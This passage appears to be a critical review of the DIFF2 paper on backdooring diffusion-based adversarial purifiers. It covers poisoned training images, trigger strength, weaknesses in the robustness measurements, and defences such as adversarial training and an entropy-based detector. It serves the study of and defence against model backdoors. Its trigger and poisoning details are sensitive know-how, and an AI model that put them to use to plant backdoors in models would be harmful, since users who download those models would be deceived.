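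Poisoning 2% of the victim's pictures is nearly as effective as supplying a finished backdoored model. The altered pictures look normal and need no false labels or captions, so a filter that looks for mismatches would not detect them. The attacker must still get the same faint pattern into hundreds of the victim's pictures, and a filter that searches the collection for a repeated overlay might detect it. Nobody seems to have tested such a filter on these pictures.

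### Robust accuracy, measured the easy way

Unlike other backdoored models, a backdoored purifier also has to stop adversarial attacks, because its user will probably check that it does. In the paper's experiments, it did so nearly as well as a clean purifier. With DDPM on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under projected gradient descent was 84.5% for the backdoored purifier and 86.3% for the clean one. Under AutoAttack, it was 83.9% and 86.1%.

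These figures are too high to come from attacks that went through the purifier, since projected gradient descent through the purifier cuts DiffPure's accuracy to below 50%. Li and colleagues never state that their attacks accounted for the purifier, and one of their graphs makes it very unlikely. Accuracy stayed near 90% as the allowed change rose from 4/255 to 20/255, but an attacker optimizing against the purifier would surely have lowered it further with a change five times as large.

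The evidence for preserved robustness therefore covers only attackers who don't know the purifier is there. It supports the claim that a user running standard tests would notice nothing, but it doesn't show that the backdoored purifier is as strong as a clean one against an informed attacker, which was the main selling point of purification. A test with exact gradients might even expose the backdoor. Retraining has given the model a direction in which changes survive cleaning, and if an optimizer found it, the backdoored model would score clearly lower than a clean one.

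The paper also reports accuracy of 85.9% to 87.1% against perturbations with limited L2 norm. It applies the limit of 8/255 to the norm of the whole perturbation, which is about 55 times stricter than the usual limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value. Almost any classifier would do well against perturbations this small.

### Attempts to stop it

The simplest countermeasure, re-projection, pulls every pixel of the purified picture back to within a set distance of the submitted one. It assumes that a tampered purifier adds something harmful, so it doesn't stop DIFF2, where the harmful change is already in the submitted picture. With a limit of 8/255, the attack still succeeded 85.6% of the time. Re-projection also restores the perturbations that purification is supposed to remove, so accuracy under ordinary attacks dropped to 33.4%.

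Adversarial training of the victim's classifier worked much better. The classifiers below were trained on perturbations of up to 8/255. In the last column, the attacker responded with an adversarially trained surrogate and a higher $\alpha$, for example 0.2.

| Victim's classifier | Error on normal pictures | Original DIFF2 | Adapted DIFF2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 23.9% | 26.7% | 61.7% |
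| ResNet-50 | 19.8% | 22.2% | 49.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 17.8% | 22.7% | 59.5% |
| ViT | 26.5% | 28.4% | 55.2% |

With adversarial training, the original attack's trigger raised the error rate only two to five points above normal. The adapted attack regained much of the original's strength, though its targeted version succeeded only 20% to 37% of the time. The paper's conclusion that an attacker can largely counteract adversarial training seems too pessimistic, because the attacker had to use a stronger trigger that people would be more likely to notice. With $\alpha = 0.2$, this trigger can change a pixel by up to 51 brightness levels, about six times the limit the classifiers were trained for. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on normal pictures by several points.

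Pruning the neurons most sensitive to small changes in the weights removed the backdoor only by ruining the model. When the targeted attack's success rate fell below 20%, accuracy on clean images was below 25%.

Li and colleagues did not run Elijah but argue that it would fail because it looks for a trigger in the starting noise and expects identical outputs. The argument is convincing, and the noise schedule supports it. At timestep 1,000, the only one that Elijah examines, a picture has a weight of 0.006. A trigger blended in at 5% therefore contributes about 0.0003, and DIFF2 trains on triggered pictures only up to timestep 300 anyway. PureDiffusion also searches for a trigger in the noise, even though Truong and Le name purification and certification among the uses that a backdoored model could compromise.

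### The entropy test

The researchers also designed a detector for their own attack. It relies on noise making normal and triggered pictures more alike, which Nie and colleagues also used to justify purification. The defender takes normal pictures, adds noise up to timestep 1,000 and denoises them with the suspect model. A clean model generates a varied mix of pictures, but a backdoored one has learned to treat triggered pictures as normal too, so some of the pictures it generates should contain the trigger, and the classifier will put those into the attacker's class.

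The defender then measures the entropy of the classifier's answers, which is highest when all classes are equally common. In the 2024 preprint, the entropies of clean models and models with an untargeted backdoor overlapped significantly. The 2025 version takes repeated measurements, discards outliers and smooths the rest with a moving average. In a test on 10 clean and 10 backdoored models, with five measurements of 100 pictures each, a threshold of about 2.2 separated the two groups perfectly.

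The threshold leaves little margin. With ten classes the entropy cannot exceed 2.30, and even a perfectly balanced generator would average about 2.26 on samples of 100 images. A clean model that generates slightly too many cats could fall below the threshold. The researchers also evaluated the threshold on the same 20 models they used to set it.

A more serious gap is that the published test does not cover the poisoning version of the attack. If a model generates the pattern about as often as the pattern appeared in its training data, a 2% poison rate would put it in about two of every hundred pictures, which would hardly change the entropy. That model would still misclassify 79.1% of triggered pictures. The paper acknowledges another limit, that triggers harmless by themselves, such as the corner patch, leave the entropy unchanged.

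### One pattern or a new attack for every picture

An informed attacker can already defeat clean purifiers. Kassis and colleagues used smooth image changes that left DiffPure with almost no accuracy. DIFF2 still leaves the classifier with about 18% accuracy on triggered images, so it is unclear why an attacker would plant a backdoor.

The main reason to backdoor a purifier instead of attacking pictures one at a time is that it takes less computation per picture when there are many pictures. Attacking a single picture through a purifier can take 400,000 runs of the denoiser. Fine-tuning for DIFF2 takes 20 passes over two versions of 50,000 pictures, or about two million runs, which is about as much as attacking five pictures individually. After that, the attacker just adds the trigger to each new picture. Only the backdoor would be practical for a spammer with a million pictures or someone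 who has to alter a live video feed.

An attacker who optimizes each picture needs the purifier's weights and the classifier, or close substitutes. DIFF2's attacker doesn't need the victim's classifier, though the pattern works poorly if that classifier is very different from the surrogates. But DIFF2 requires the victim to adopt a particular model or set of pictures, which most attackers can't arrange. A clean purifier downloaded from its original developers is exposed only to attackers who optimize each picture.

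A fixed pattern is also a liability for the attacker, because anyone who obtains it can use it, and a defender can check every upload for it. Computing a new perturbation for each picture leaves no shared pattern to look for.

The study lacks a comparison that would show how much the backdoor itself adds. Its baseline is a pattern that the attacker optimized against a bare classifier and then sent through a clean purifier, where it failed. A fairer baseline would be a single pattern optimized through the clean purifier, which would also need no extra computation per picture and no tampering. The success of smooth perturbations suggests that such a pattern might do much better than 11.6%, although making one pattern work for every picture is harder than making one for each.

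### What the user of a downloaded purifier can check

Someone who downloads a purifier can measure its accuracy on normal pictures and under standard attacks, and a model backdoored with DIFF2 passes both tests. Comparing the file's checksum with the publisher's confirms that nobody swapped the file during distribution, but it doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker or if someone poisoned the publisher's training data.

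The entropy test is worth running because it needs only the model, some normal pictures and the user's own classifier. A low score is a good reason to reject the model, but for the reasons above, a high score is weak reassurance.

The published tests do not include the obvious precaution of passing each picture through a second purifier from an unrelated source. Since a clean purifier makes the trigger nearly harmless, the second one should remove the pattern that the first one kept. This would take longer and lose some accuracy, and it would fail if both models had learned from the same poisoned pictures, which is conceivable when everybody trains on the same web collections. A less demanding variant would purify each picture with both models separately and flag it when the classifier's answers differ.

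Li and colleagues also did not report whether further fine-tuning on clean pictures removes the backdoor. The training method in *ADBM* would be worth testing. It teaches the denoiser to turn noisy attacked pictures back into their clean originals, which is nearly the reverse of what DIFF2 teaches. A faint universal pattern is one kind of attack, so this training might erase it. It is unclear whether it would work on a pattern that was missing from the training examples.

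Users can avoid the first scenario by training their own model. This is practical for small images but usually not for larger ones, and the poisoning version of the attack would still threaten anyone who trains on images from untrusted sources.

Later research has largely overlooked DIFF2. *Backdoor Sentinel* (February 2026) defends image-generation models. *DiffSafeMerge* (2026) reviews BadDiffusion, TrojDiff, VillanDiffusion and UIBDiffusion, all attacks on generation, and notes that existing defenses cannot trace a risk to its origin when a user combines several unverified models. The survey by Alotaibi and Ahmed discusses purification's weakness in terms of attackers who compute gradients through the denoising chain. No independent group appears to have reproduced DIFF2's results or published a defense against it by late 2026. According to Li and colleagues, purification was still in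 the research phase and had seen little practical use when the DIFF2 paper came out.
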